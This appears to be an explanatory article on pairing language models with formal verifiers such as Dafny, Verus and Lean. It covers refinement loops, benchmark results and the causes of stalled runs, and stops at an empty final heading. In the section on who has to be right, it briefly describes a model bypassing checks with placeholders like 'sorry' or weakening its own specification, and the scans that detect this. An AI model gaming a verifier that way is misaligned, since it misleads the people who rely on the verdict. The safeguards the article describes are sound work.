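# Verifying Software with Language Models and Formal Verifiers: How Reliable Is Iterative Refinement?

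## How do a language model and a formal verifier work together?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do, on every possible execution. A formal verifier is the tool that finds or checks the proof. The technique is old but still rare outside critical systems, mostly because the proofs take so much labour. *Baldur* (First, Rabe and colleagues, 2023) cites CompCert, a verified C compiler whose proof is more than three times as long as the compiler itself.

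Large language models can write programs and proofs quickly, but they make many mistakes, which a verifier catches. Since about 2023, researchers have therefore combined the two in a refinement loop. The model proposes a program or a proof, and the verifier checks it. If the check fails, a script sends the error messages back to the model for another attempt. Each proposal and its check make up one round. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a proposal or after a set number of rounds.

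### What a proof covers and a test does not

A test runs a program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a function might add the whole numbers from 1 to n in unsigned 32-bit arithmetic, where any total of 2³² or more wraps round to a smaller number. It returns the right answer for every n up to 92,681 and a wrong one for every larger n, so tests with 0, 1, 10 and 1,000 will all pass. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) repeats the traditional point that tests can typically show the presence of bugs but not their absence. One of its examples is Shellshock, a security hole that was in the Unix shell Bash for 25 years.

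A verifier treats `n` as an unknown and tries to prove that the function meets its specification for all values of `n` at once. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, two lines specify the sum function. The line `requires n >= 0` is a precondition, which every caller must guarantee. The line `ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2` is a postcondition, which the result `s` must satisfy whenever the function returns.

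The verifier derives a list of proof obligations from the program and its specification. These are separate logical statements that must all hold. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort them into five kinds: postconditions on exit, preconditions at each call, safety conditions (such as an array index staying in range), loop invariants, and termination, which needs a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot shrink forever.

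Many verifiers then pass the obligations to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The formula may contain arithmetic, arrays or operations on bits. Dafny uses the solver Z3, as does Verus, a verifier for Rust. The verifier submits the negation of each obligation. If the solver shows that no values satisfy the negation, the obligation holds for all values. If it finds values that do, they describe a way the obligation might fail.

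Loops make this hard. The official guide to Dafny explains why: nobody can tell in advance how many times a program will go round a loop, yet the proof has to cover every number of passes. The standard answer is a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- The invariant holds when the program first reaches the loop.
- If the invariant and the loop's condition both hold, then the invariant still holds after one execution of the loop's body.
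- The invariant, together with the fact that the loop's condition has become false, implies what the program needs afterwards, typically the postcondition.

A verifier checks a loop invariant by ordinary mathematical induction. Checking a proposed invariant is fairly mechanical, but finding one takes some insight into what the loop is for. *Loops and invariants*, a page in the Verus tutorial, notes that `true` is usually too weak to be useful and `false` is too strong because it never holds. Ma and colleagues call writing such annotations the bottleneck in practice, and it is a large part of the work that people now give to language models.

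### Bounded model checkers, deductive verifiers and proof assistants

ESBMC, a tool mainly for C and C++ that has since gained front ends for Python, Rust and other languages, is a bounded model checker. It copies out the body of each loop up to k times, which leaves a program without loops, and turns the result into one formula. Write I for the condition on the starting state, T for a single step of the program and φ for the property that should hold. The solver then looks for a sequence of states s₀, …, s_k that satisfies

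I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(s_{k−1}, s_k) ∧ (¬φ(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(s_k)).

Any solution is a counterexample, a concrete run with values for all the variables that breaks the property within k steps. Nobody has to write an invariant, and *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey co-written by the tool's lead developer, stresses how quickly the method finds shallow bugs. But if there is no solution, a counterexample longer than k steps may still exist, as *Model Checking C++ Programs* (2021) points out. *Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants* (Rocha, Ismail and colleagues, 2015) gives a loop of a few lines that adds a constant n times, where n can be any unsigned 32-bit number from 1 up. To settle the property by unrolling alone, the checker would need up to 2³² − 1 copies of the loop body.

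Their solution is k-induction, which runs three checks for each k in turn. The base case searches for a violation within k passes and, if it finds one, stops with the verdict "false" and a trace. The forward condition checks whether any run can need more than k passes. If none can, the search has covered every run and the verdict is "true". The inductive step tries to prove that whenever the property has held for k passes in a row, it also holds for the next one. If the proof succeeds, the verdict is again "true". If no check has produced a verdict by the largest permitted k, the algorithm returns "unknown".

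The inductive step can fail on a correct program because it starts from any sequence of k states in which the property holds, including states that no real run reaches. For the sum function, such a sequence might begin with the counter at 3 and the running total at 100, which makes the final total wrong. Increasing k does not help, because a larger n still allows a sequence of unreachable states. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), which applies the tool to industrial controllers, reports that a property such as "this arithmetic does not overflow" can usually be proved at small k, while one that depends on an internal counter may stay unknown. Adding an invariant that rules out the unreachable states lets the proof proceed.

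Deductive verifiers such as Dafny and Verus have no bound k. They rely on annotations instead and check each part of a program separately. When one method calls another, Dafny uses only the callee's preconditions and postconditions, not its body. By default, Verus also checks a loop separately from the function around it, so any fact from the function's precondition that the loop needs must be repeated in the loop's invariants. Checking parts separately keeps the solver fast, but a fact that a reader can easily see three lines earlier may be unavailable where the proof needs it.

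In proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, a person or a model writes the proof as a series of steps, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. This makes proof assistants suitable for almost any mathematics, but they automate much less of the work than an SMT solver does. Bursuc and colleagues explain that Dafny and Verus interleave code and proof in one text, whereas in Lean the program is a definition and its correctness is a separate theorem about that definition.

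### Proved, refuted or not settled

A verifier can end with a proof, a counterexample, or neither. ESBMC reports which of the three occurred. Dafny and Verus mostly give the same kind of error for the last two: the solver could not prove an obligation, which does not by itself show whether the program is wrong.

The Dafny guide gives an example of an error caused by a real mistake. A method takes x and y and returns x + y and x − y, and its postcondition requires the first result to be greater than x and the second to be less than x. Dafny correctly rejects the method because y might be zero or negative. Adding the precondition `0 < y` fixes it. The guide says another common cause of errors is that the prover is not "clever" enough to find a proof that exists, and that it can be difficult to tell which cause is responsible.

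*The Dafny Integrated Development Environment* (2014) lists five possible causes of a failed verification: the code, the specification, the proof of a lemma, missing information, and an incompleteness of the solver. In its example, the cause is a method named `Fill` whose postcondition is too weak. The editor displays a specific index, 2804, at which a postcondition cannot be verified. This looks like a counterexample, but adding one line to the specification removes the error. *VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that in Verus, an unproved obligation does not by itself establish a bug. This seriously complicates a refinement loop, because the model that receives the error has to work out whether to change the code or the proof.

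Better engineering can reduce the number of unsettled cases but cannot eliminate them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program eventually halts. Suppose a verifier always stopped with a correct verdict of "proved" or "refuted". To learn whether a program P halts, one could add an assertion that is always false directly after P and run the verifier on the result. The assertion fails exactly when P reaches its end, so "refuted" would mean that P halts and "proved" that it runs forever. The verifier would then decide the question Turing showed to be undecidable, so it cannot exist. Any sound verifier (one that never accepts a program that violates its specification) must therefore give up or run forever on some inputs. Turing's theorem doesn't apply to programs with a fixed amount of memory, since they have finitely many states, but verifying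 them can still be impractical, as the example with 2³² − 1 copies of a loop body shows.

### A small program in four rounds

The sum function gives a simple example of the refinement loop. Its specification is the two lines given earlier, and the code below is adapted from *Setup & Installation*, a teaching sheet for a Dafny lab. The drafts that follow are made-up examples, not output from a particular model, but they contain typical mistakes.

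```
var i := 0;      // the next number to add
s := 0;          // the total so far
while i <= n {
  s := s + i;    // add the number
  i := i + 1;    // move on to the next one
}
```

In the first round, the model reads the two specification lines and writes the body. The code is correct, but Dafny rejects it with the message "a postcondition could not be proved on this return path" and a pointer to the `ensures` line. (*DafnyBench* (2024), a collection of Dafny programs for testing models, reproduces the same message from another program.) Without an invariant, the proof can use only the fact that `i <= n` is false after the loop, which doesn't relate `s` to any other value.

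The script now sends the model its own program along with that message. In the second round, the model adds an invariant that describes the running total, `s == i * (i - 1) / 2`. It holds at the start, where both sides are 0, and each pass preserves it because i(i − 1)/2 + i equals (i + 1)i/2. Dafny still prints the same message and reports the same number of errors, even though the draft is now much closer to a proof. The error remains because the proof establishes only that i is greater than n on exit. It doesn't rule out that i is far greater than n, in which case the formula gives a different total.

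So the model needs an upper limit on i, and in round three it writes the natural one, `0 <= i <= n`. The postcondition error disappears, but only because the invariant gives i ≤ n while the end of the loop gives i > n, and any postcondition follows from a contradiction. Dafny still rejects the program because it also checks the invariant itself, and the last pass raises i from n to n + 1. The new error is that the invariant "could not be proved to be maintained by the loop", a message that *Leveraging Large Language Models to Boost Dafny's Developers Productivity* (2024) quotes from Dafny.

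In round four the model changes the limit on i to `0 <= i <= n + 1`. When the program's loop exits, i is now greater than n and at most n + 1, so it equals n + 1. Substituting that into the first invariant gives s = (n + 1)n/2, which is the postcondition. Dafny finishes with 0 errors, and refinement stops.

Real models do leave out that upper limit. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a model found the correct relation between the variables and a lower bound for the counter j, but omitted the upper bound j ≤ m + 1. When given feedback that didn't pinpoint the error, the model replaced the correct relation.

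In each of these rounds, the model receives only the task, the latest program and a few lines of error text. *SkillForge* (2026) reproduces its system's prompt for missing invariants, which contains the program, the verifier's error, the three conditions on an invariant and an instruction to return the complete program. The prompt omits the solver's internal search, which might explain why a proof failed. Bursuc and colleagues use a similarly simple setup. Their first prompt requests code and proof, and each later one includes the latest file and its errors. A run counts as a failure after five unsuccessful attempts, or ten for one hard group of tasks.

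Other systems vary how much the model decides. In Ma and colleagues' system, the model is an agent that chooses on each turn whether to verify the code, run it on an input, check its own work for forbidden changes or submit. The pipelines that Jiang and colleagues study leave the model fewer choices. They sort the errors into types, pick one type and use a repair prompt for that type alone. If the result fails the pipeline's checks, the next round starts from the program as it was before the repair.

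### Two recorded runs

Jiang and colleagues recorded runs on nearly the same sum program, written in Verus with 64-bit machine integers. Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, so overflow wasn't an issue in the example above, but the Verus proof must also show that no intermediate total exceeds the largest 64-bit number. Verus' *Putting It All Together* explains a 32-bit version. A precondition keeps the final total in range, and a separate lemma, proved by induction, shows that the totals only grow, so the earlier ones fit too.

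In the recorded case, the first program already had invariants. Verus reported "5 verified, 1 errors" and flagged an invariant at the end of the loop body and a possible overflow. A pipeline using the model DeepSeek-Chat repaired the invariant first, then worked on an assertion and then the overflow. After five rounds, Verus reported 9 verified and 0 errors. The total presumably rose because the repairs added proof material that Verus also had to check. Another sequence of repairs from the same starting program did not succeed within its five rounds. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *The 4/δ Bound* that such loops may oscillate or diverge.

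New errors are normal on the way to a proof. In Verus' *Devising Loop Invariants*, a human works through a Fibonacci function. Adding two invariants removes the postcondition error, but Verus then reports that one of the new invariants does not hold. A simple error count would show no progress at that point.

Ma and colleagues print a tidier run in their appendix. The program returns a reversed copy of a list and models a routine from Django, a web framework. The verifier is Nagini, which handles Python and requires explicit permission for every read or write of memory. The model is a Qwen system with 35 billion parameters that the researchers had trained on verifier feedback. It first ran Nagini on the unchanged program, and Nagini reported that the loop lacked permission to read the input list. The model added that permission and an invariant relating the result so far to the part of the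 list already reversed. Nagini then reported missing permission for the result list, and after the model supplied it, an index that might be out of range. The model added the invariant `0 <= i and i <= len(elements)`, and Nagini accepted the program on the fourth turn. Each error message identified what was missing, unlike the repeated postcondition error in the sum example.

### What models write, and who has to be right

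Models write four kinds of text in these loops: code, specifications, invariants and other proof annotations, and complete proofs. Ma and colleagues train models on two tasks: adding annotations to existing code, and writing both code and proof from a specification. Bursuc and colleagues call the second task "vericoding".

Baldur, from 2023, is an early example of using a language model to write proofs. First and colleagues fine-tuned Minerva, a language model with mathematical training, to write whole Isabelle proofs at once. Earlier systems had mostly predicted one step at a time and searched among the possibilities. A second model received the theorem, a failed proof and Isabelle's error message, and attempted a new proof. In their worked example, the failed proof began an induction without handling infinite sets, and Isabelle returned the error "Unable to figure out induct rule". Together,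 Baldur and an older tool, Thor, proved 65.7 percent of 6,336 theorems. Trials with Dafny from the same period were less successful. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Boost Dafny's Developers Productivity* reports that GPT-4's proofs of three lemmas contained many syntax errors, and that in a further test the model's hints made sense to the researchers but Dafny did not accept them. According to the chronology in *The 4/δ Bound*, researchers were also feeding invariants written by language models to bounded model checkers by 2024, and in 2025 ESBMC-AI combined a language model with ESBMC to repair faulty C code.

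In all of these systems, only the verifier's verdict counts, so the model can be wrong in any way and any number of times. The false limit in round three of the sum example only wasted one round, because Dafny checks invariants instead of accepting them as facts. The ESBMC survey of Dantas and colleagues describes the same safeguard for k-induction, where the tool checks a language model's invariant with the SMT solver before using it to strengthen the inductive step. Without that check, a single false invariant could rule out the states in which a faulty program goes wrong, and the tool would declare the program safe.

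Because the verifier checks each draft, nobody needs to understand how the model arrived at it, and a cheap, unreliable model can help produce a reliable result. But this works only if the verifier is sound and the model cannot change the specification or bypass the checks. Bursuc and colleagues therefore scan each draft for bypasses such as `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, while Ma and colleagues also compare the returned specification with the original, clause by clause. Even then, acceptance means only that the program matches its specification, not that it does what its users need. The specification is more likely to differ from those needs if the model can edit it, which one prompt in *SkillForge* allows when the existing specification is too weak to prove the program correct.

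## How often do these pipelines succeed today?

In September 2025, the best language model produced verified programs for fewer than one in five tasks in a large Lean benchmark. By November 2026, several systems had solved almost every task in the better-known collections of single-function tasks, often for a dollar or less per task. Results are much less certain for modules and repositories, where proofs must cover many functions together.

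### The vericoding benchmark of 2025

The earlier figures come from Bursuc and colleagues, who collected 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, existing verification benchmarks and the documentation of numerical libraries. They tested nine models on more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages. Each model had the usual five rounds per vericoding task, or ten for tasks in the hard group, which involve very large integers.

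At least one of the nine models solved 82.2 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2 percent in Verus and 26.8 percent in Lean. These figures pool up to 45 rounds per task (90 for the large integers), so they overstate what any single pipeline achieves. The best single model reached 67.5 percent in Dafny (Claude Opus 4.1), 30.9 percent in Verus and 17.9 percent in Lean (both GPT-5). The researchers also inspected a sample of accepted solutions and found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations from a different language, so some successes were easier than intended.

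The gap between languages is partly due to the setup. Verus proofs must also rule out overflow, as in the sum example. A person writing Lean sees the state of the proof after every step, whereas these models received Lean's output only five times per task. If this limited feedback held the models back, a model that can query Lean freely should do much better, and the results from 2026 support this.

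Dafny scores were already high on the easier task of adding annotations to finished programs. The best result on DafnyBench's 782 programs rose from 68 percent in mid-2024 to 89 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. Ma and colleagues later used verifier feedback to train a model that writes the code as well as the annotations. This training raised the model's DafnyBench score from 66.1 to 93.5 percent.

### Single functions in late 2026

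VeriContest, published in May 2026, contains 1,007 competitive-programming problems, each with a Rust solution, a Verus specification and a Verus proof. Given the code and specification, the best of ten models, GPT-5.5, produced an accepted proof for 13.95 percent of the problems in a single try. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs for all 1,007 problems. The paper's tool, Rust-Prover, translates the code and specifications into Lean, which yields 1,325 theorems, and agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The slowest took 70 minutes, and the most expensive cost $5.67.

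Those two results differ in the model, the proof language, and whether the model had one try or repeated feedback. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran a simpler test that is close to the basic refinement loop. They gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task, without tools, for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and allowed up to ten rounds. Verus accepted 18 proofs (36 percent) in the first round and 49 (98 percent) by the tenth, with a median of two rounds and $0.92 per proof.

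Success still depends heavily on the model. On a sample of ten theorems, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra proved all ten at every level of reasoning effort, while Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, proved none at any level. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, proved none at the two lowest levels and eight at the two highest. In a second run of the whole benchmark, however, Luna tried every theorem first and proved 1,146 of them, and Opus proved the other 179. The recorded cost fell from $1,792 to $643, though the median time per proof rose to 32 minutes.

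Two older Lean benchmarks, VERINA (189 tasks) and AlgoVeri (77 textbook algorithms), show a similar change. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores on both. General-purpose models proved between 10.6 and 19.6 percent of VERINA, even with 128 attempts per task. Systems that revise their proofs using Lean's feedback all proved at least 84.7 percent, although some also run newer models. The EUREKA system, which uses the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proved 188 VERINA tasks at an average of 6 cents per task. The remaining task cannot be proved because its statement lacks a precondition, and EUREKA proved that statement false. EUREKA also proved all of AlgoVeri, where it had to write the programs as well, at an average of 9 cents per task. As recently as May 2026, a system described in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive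 Inference* (Tan, 2026) solved only 7 of 42 previously unsolved VERINA tasks.

Scores this high no longer distinguish between systems, so researchers have made harder tasks. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) settled every VERINA and AlgoVeri task with a system named EasyProver, then tested it on a new set, AEGIS. To create AEGIS, one AI agent solved programming puzzles in Rust, a tool translated the solutions into Lean, and another agent wrote theorems about them. With 30 minutes for each theorem, EasyProver proved 52.7 percent of a sample of 2,000, ranging from 66.7 percent for easy puzzles to 37.6 percent for hard ones. Some of the theorems it neither proved nor refuted may be false, since an agent wrote them.

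*AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) uses specifications written by people, which rules out much of that doubt. It translates 159 Rust programs into Lean and gives each agent up to 100 tool calls per proof (400 for one small model). Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0 percent of the programs, while the next best agent, with GPT-6 Sol, proved only 18.9 percent. Opus proved 89.2 percent of the smaller programs but 50.0 percent of the larger ones, which average 289 lines of Rust and often have to satisfy a named theorem from the literature. The same model cleared VeriContest. Program length and the mathematics in the specification probably explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks, but the VeriContest agents also had three hours per theorem and unlimited runs of Lean.

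### Modules and repositories

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on whole repositories, which contain many functions and specifications that depend on one another. It includes 43 Lean repositories adapted from real projects, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. In the main test, an agent has 90 minutes to write all of a repository's functions and prove all its specifications. The repository counts as solved only if every proof passes. GPT-5.5, at a high level of reasoning effort, solved 27 of the 43, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 2. Ten repositories remained unsolved in every configuration, even when the agents received finished code and only had to write the proofs.

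GPT-5.5 proved 87.3 percent of the individual specifications. If its failures were spread evenly, it would complete a repository with the average number of specifications, 63, about once in 5,000 tries. But it completed more than half of the repositories, so the failures must be heavily clustered. Nine of the 16 unfinished repositories had more than ten specifications left to prove. Ye and colleagues report that these unproved specifications typically share a few invariants that the agent never found.

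One missing fact can block many proofs. Suppose a program stores its accounts in a sorted list and looks them up by binary search. The lookup is correct only while the list is sorted, so the agent must prove that every function that inserts, deletes or merges accounts keeps it sorted. The agent can state this fact once, as a lemma, and use it for all of these functions. If it works on each specification separately instead, it has to rediscover the fact every time and may choose incompatible versions.

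The completed Vero repositories do look like the work of the first kind of agent. Of the 82 complete solutions across all agents and both forms of the test, 80 had a helper lemma that at least two specifications relied on, and 65 had one that at least five relied on. Runs also failed more often on specifications that needed long chains of lemmas. Ye and colleagues took the proofs from GPT-5.5's complete solutions and checked how the other runs did on the same specifications. When the code was not supplied, those runs proved 83.9 percent of the specifications for which GPT-5.5 had needed no helper lemma, but 50.6 percent of those for which it had needed a chain of four or more.

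*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence because it keeps the target fixed and removes the lemmas. For each target, it starts from a verified Rust project and creates a series of versions of the same task, each with less of the original proof. In the final version, the agent has to prove the target without any of the supporting lemmas. With $5 per attempt, the strongest agent solved the final version for 52 of 60 targets. Its failures were concentrated among the targets with the longest series. Because those series contain so many of the versions, the agent reliably solved only 35 percent of all versions. The removed lemmas weren't the only possible ones, since successful proofs by GPT-6 Sol rarely reproduced them and divided the argument differently.

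Navigating a large project seems to be a smaller problem. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, tested general coding agents on 100 proof obligations from 11 Lean repositories, a subset of the VeriSoftBench benchmark. In each task, the agent proves one theorem and can use the rest of the repository. Two of these agents, Claude Code and Codex, solved between 93 and 100 of the tasks with up to eight attempts per task and three compilations per attempt, at a total cost of $68 to $157. In Vero, too, specifications that involved several modules were hardly more likely to fail, but the failure rate rose when a specification called the same function repeatedly or used definitions supplied with the repository.

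Keeping files consistent with each other is harder when the agent also writes the code, because changing one function can break proofs elsewhere. A third of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unproved failed because the project no longer compiled. But the freedom to choose the code sometimes helped. In five cases, an agent replaced an awkward reference algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. It then proved all 250 specifications involved, compared with 201 when it had to work with the original code.

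A study of concurrent programs, in which several threads share memory, allows a closer comparison between small and large tasks. In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) deleted proof annotations from four open-source Verus projects and gave agents 20 minutes to restore them. The study has 75 focused tasks, most with gaps in a single function, and 17 module tasks, which each combine the gaps of a whole module. Four agent programs, all running GPT-5.6 Luna, completed 75 to 85 percent of the focused tasks and 29 to 47 percent of the module tasks.

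Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that coordinating several repairs is harder than making them one by one, but their results only weakly support this. A module combines about four of the focused tasks on average, so an agent that solved each one independently at the observed rates would complete only about a third to a half of the modules. Agents also had the same 20 minutes for a module as for a single task. A follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6 provides somewhat stronger evidence. It solved five of the seven focused tasks that every agent had failed, but only one of the seven unsolved modules.

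Neither Vero nor VerusWeave tested the models that cleared VeriContest, so the difference between results on functions and on repositories is partly due to the models. Some evidence also suggests that agents can build very large proofs over a longer period. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project in which many Claude Code agents work in parallel on a proof of xv6, a small operating system. The development has reached 1.6 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq. The agents share one repository, and a server continually rechecks the proofs. If the specifications of two parts conflict, the proof of the top-level theorem fails, which exposes the mistake. This is a single project, so it gives no success rate.

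### What a success rate hides

The budgets behind these scores differ so much that the percentages don't form a ranking.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Budget | Best result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, Lean | 2,361 programs with proofs | 5 rounds, or 10 for large integers | 17.9% | Bursuc and colleagues |
| VeriContest, Lean | 1,325 theorems | 40 official checks and 3 hours, with free Lean runs in between | 100% | Serbanuta and colleagues |
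| VeriContest, Verus | 50 problems with the longest proofs | 10 rounds and 3 hours | 49 of 50 | Serbanuta and colleagues |
| VERINA | 189 proofs | 10,000 turns per run, plus restarts | 188 of 189 | Ganguly and colleagues (EUREKA) |
| AEGIS | 2,000 theorems | 30 minutes | 52.7% | Ganguly and colleagues (EasyProver) |
| AutoSpec | 159 proofs | 100 tool calls | 73.0% | Li and Wang |
| SeVerus | 60 targets without their lemmas | $5 per attempt, up to 3 attempts | 52 of 60 | Silva and colleagues |
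| Vero | 43 repositories | 90 minutes | 27 of 43 | Ye and colleagues |
| VerusWeave | 17 modules | 20 minutes | 8 of 17 | Ribeiro and colleagues |

The meaning of "iteration" also varies between experiments. In the Lean run on VeriContest, 944 of the 1,325 proofs passed the first official check, 238 the second and 89 the third, and none needed more than seven. These counts leave out most of the revision, because an agent could test its work in Lean any number of times before asking for an official check. The Verus rerun counted every verifier call, so its median of two rounds is a better indication of how a basic refinement loop behaves.

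A pipeline that would eventually succeed can fail because of a time limit. EUREKA eventually proved 99.5 percent of VERINA, but only 64 percent within the first 30 minutes. Its first attempts, regardless of duration, succeeded on 89.4 percent of the tasks, and restarts from saved work raised the total to 99.5 percent. Extra time helped GPT-5.5 less in Vero, where it had completed 25 repositories after 45 minutes and only two more by the end. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were still writing proofs when their time ran out, so their scores partly measure speed. About 78 percent of the specifications they left unproved had no proof text at all.

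Some runs stop well before reaching any limit. Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 the ten most expensive theorems from their second run. It gave up on all ten within about two minutes each at the lowest effort level, but proved them all at each of the two highest levels.

The program around the model also affects the results. Lwin ran GPT-5.6 Sol at the same low effort in two coding agents, and it solved 93 VeriSoftBench tasks in Codex but 67 in OpenCode. Li and Wang gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash a general guide to the proof library, with no solutions in it, and the number of programs the model proved rose from 17 to 51. A low score may therefore reflect missing documentation as much as the model's ability to reason.

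Published answers also make these results harder to interpret. VeriContest's Verus proofs have been on GitHub since May 2026, and Opus 5.5 is newer, so its training data may include some of them. VerusWeave blocks web searches during a run, but its tasks also come from public code. VeriContest's Lean proofs did not exist before, so no model could have memorised them, though a model might reproduce a useful invariant from the Verus version. In the main run, agents could also consult proofs that other agents had finished. Agents in the cheaper second run did not have that help and still proved every theorem.

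An accepted proof is still valid if the model memorised it, but memorisation makes the success rate a poorer guide to new software, for which nobody has published a proof or perhaps even a specification. Serbanuta and colleagues leave open how far their result will apply to their customers' code, where someone first has to write the specifications from scratch.

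## Why does a refinement run wander, repeat itself or stall?

Success rates show how many runs ended in a proof, but it is harder to find out why the others failed because few researchers publish their logs. In the published logs, some runs try the same kind of repair up to 20 times in a row without success. The causes range from vague error messages to tasks that no model could complete.

### Three failures in a log

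Suppose a log records three things for each round t: the program Pₜ, the set of errors Eₜ and the number xₜ of obligations that the verifier has proved. A script can then test for each failure:

- A stall is a series of rounds in which x never rises above its highest value from before the series.
- A cycle is a return to an earlier program, or an earlier set of errors, after at least one round with a different one.
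- Wandering is a series of rounds in which the program is new each time and the errors keep changing, but x shows no upward trend. A simple test is whether the best x in the second half of the series beats the best x in the first half.

One run can fail several of these tests. Wandering and cycling usually keep x from rising, so they tend to count as stalls too. A run can also stall without wandering or cycling if its program and error stay the same.

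A script that applies these tests should compare errors by their kind and by the expression they concern, because line numbers shift with every edit. The count x can also mislead, because Verus counts every lemma that a repair adds, useful or not. Ma and colleagues therefore fix the list of obligations before a run starts, so that adding the trivial invariant `true` does not count as progress. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) warns that a round lost to the model provider's rate limit looks the same as a real failure.

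No fixed number of stalled rounds is the right point to stop a run. In the four-round sum example, Dafny reported the same error for the first two drafts. A script that stopped there would have ended the run two rounds before it succeeded. Checking for exact repetition is safer, and some provers already do it. The system in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) blocks an unchanged proof that has already failed and warns the model when the same formal state appears a second time.

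Ma and colleagues print a Dafny run that both stalls and cycles. The method `only_once` reports whether a key occurs exactly once in an array. Its code was correct, so the model only had to add annotations. By its second turn, the model had written three suitable invariants. The one remaining gap was between the invariants, which describe the first i elements, and the postcondition, which describes the whole array. Dafny did not infer that these are the same once i equals the array's length.

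The model identified this gap correctly. It then spent most of the remaining 19 turns rewording the same assertion, and Dafny kept returning nearly the same message. It tried a `reveal` statement on turn 9 and almost the same statement on turn 19, and both produced the same syntax error. Four times it damaged the given program so badly that the system's audit rejected the result, and twice it ended its turn without doing anything. The run stopped at its limit of 21 turns.

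Ma and colleagues call this the most common way their trained models fail. Their progress measure did not detect the problem. It reached its maximum on the second turn, apparently because the model had added the failing assertion itself, so the assertion was not on the fixed list.

*From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger set of 94 runs of VeruSAGE, a pipeline that passes each Verus error to a specialised repair agent. The runs were on a key-value store called IronKV, and half of them succeeded. In 18 runs, VeruSAGE rejected at least three repairs in a row from the agent for postconditions, which left the program unchanged. The longest streak was 20, which equals the limit for a whole run. The agent for sequences, sets and maps failed in 71 of its 73 attempts, with up to 15 rejections in a row. The paper concludes that the pipeline often keeps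 using a strategy that no longer changes the program.

### What an error message leaves open

In the `only_once` run, the model had at least identified the missing fact. Often a model has to guess whether an error comes from wrong code, a missing annotation or a solver that stopped without an answer. A wrong guess wastes a round and may also damage a correct part of the program.

The same error message from a verifier can fit two faults that need opposite repairs. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list, where Verus reports that an invariant is "not satisfied at end of loop body". The invariant may be false on some real run, in which case the model should relax it. Or it may be true but too weak to prove that it still holds after the next pass through the loop, in which case the model should strengthen it.

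The solver's output is little help. For this function, Verus produced a query of 7,083 lines, and Z3 returned "unknown" with a log of 3,130 lines. The log contained a list length of 1,681 and an index of 537 but did not specify most of the list's elements. Verus's developers have dropped support for counterexamples because such values misled users. Even successful proofs are hard to read. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (Xie and Wang, 2026) describes a program of about 30 lines for which Z3's proof takes 10,003 lines. About 82 percent of that proof is low-level steps, such as stating that a term equals itself.

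The problem occurs with VeriFast, a tool mainly for C, as well as with Verus. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) examines 1,652 errors from 354 functions that models had failed to verify with VeriFast. When the failure concerned dynamically allocated memory, the error message often did not identify the root cause.

If vague messages cause many of the failures, clearer ones should help. Yang and colleagues tested this with a system that asks the model to write a small solver query in terms of the original program. For the list function, the system fixes the length at two and finds a readable counterexample, the list [−1, −1] with the index at 1 and the maximum so far at 0. On the 146 small tasks in VerusBench, the full system proved between 51.4 and 88.4 percent, depending on the model, while a plain loop that returned Verus's own messages proved between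 43.2 and 83.6 percent.

But the full system also generates several candidate repairs per round and ranks them. With a simpler version that gave models only unchecked counterexamples and general advice on repairs, three of the five models did 1 to 4 points better than with the plain loop, and the other two did slightly worse. So vague messages probably explain only a small part of the failures on these tasks, or else models need more help to use a counterexample well.

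A clearer description of the failure still doesn't supply the idea the proof needs. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on proofs about system designs written in TLA+, a specification language, and sorts 2,068 failed attempts by cause. In 1,455 of them the proof was incomplete, usually because the agent had not found a strong enough invariant or had proved helper lemmas without connecting them to the target. In another 537, the agent handed the whole target to automatic provers without breaking it into steps, often after its own attempts had stalled. Only 31 attempts failed because of syntax errors or similar mistakes that tools report directly.

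Ye and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the missing invariants in Vero's repositories: further attempts at the individual proofs do not supply them.

### Which error to repair first

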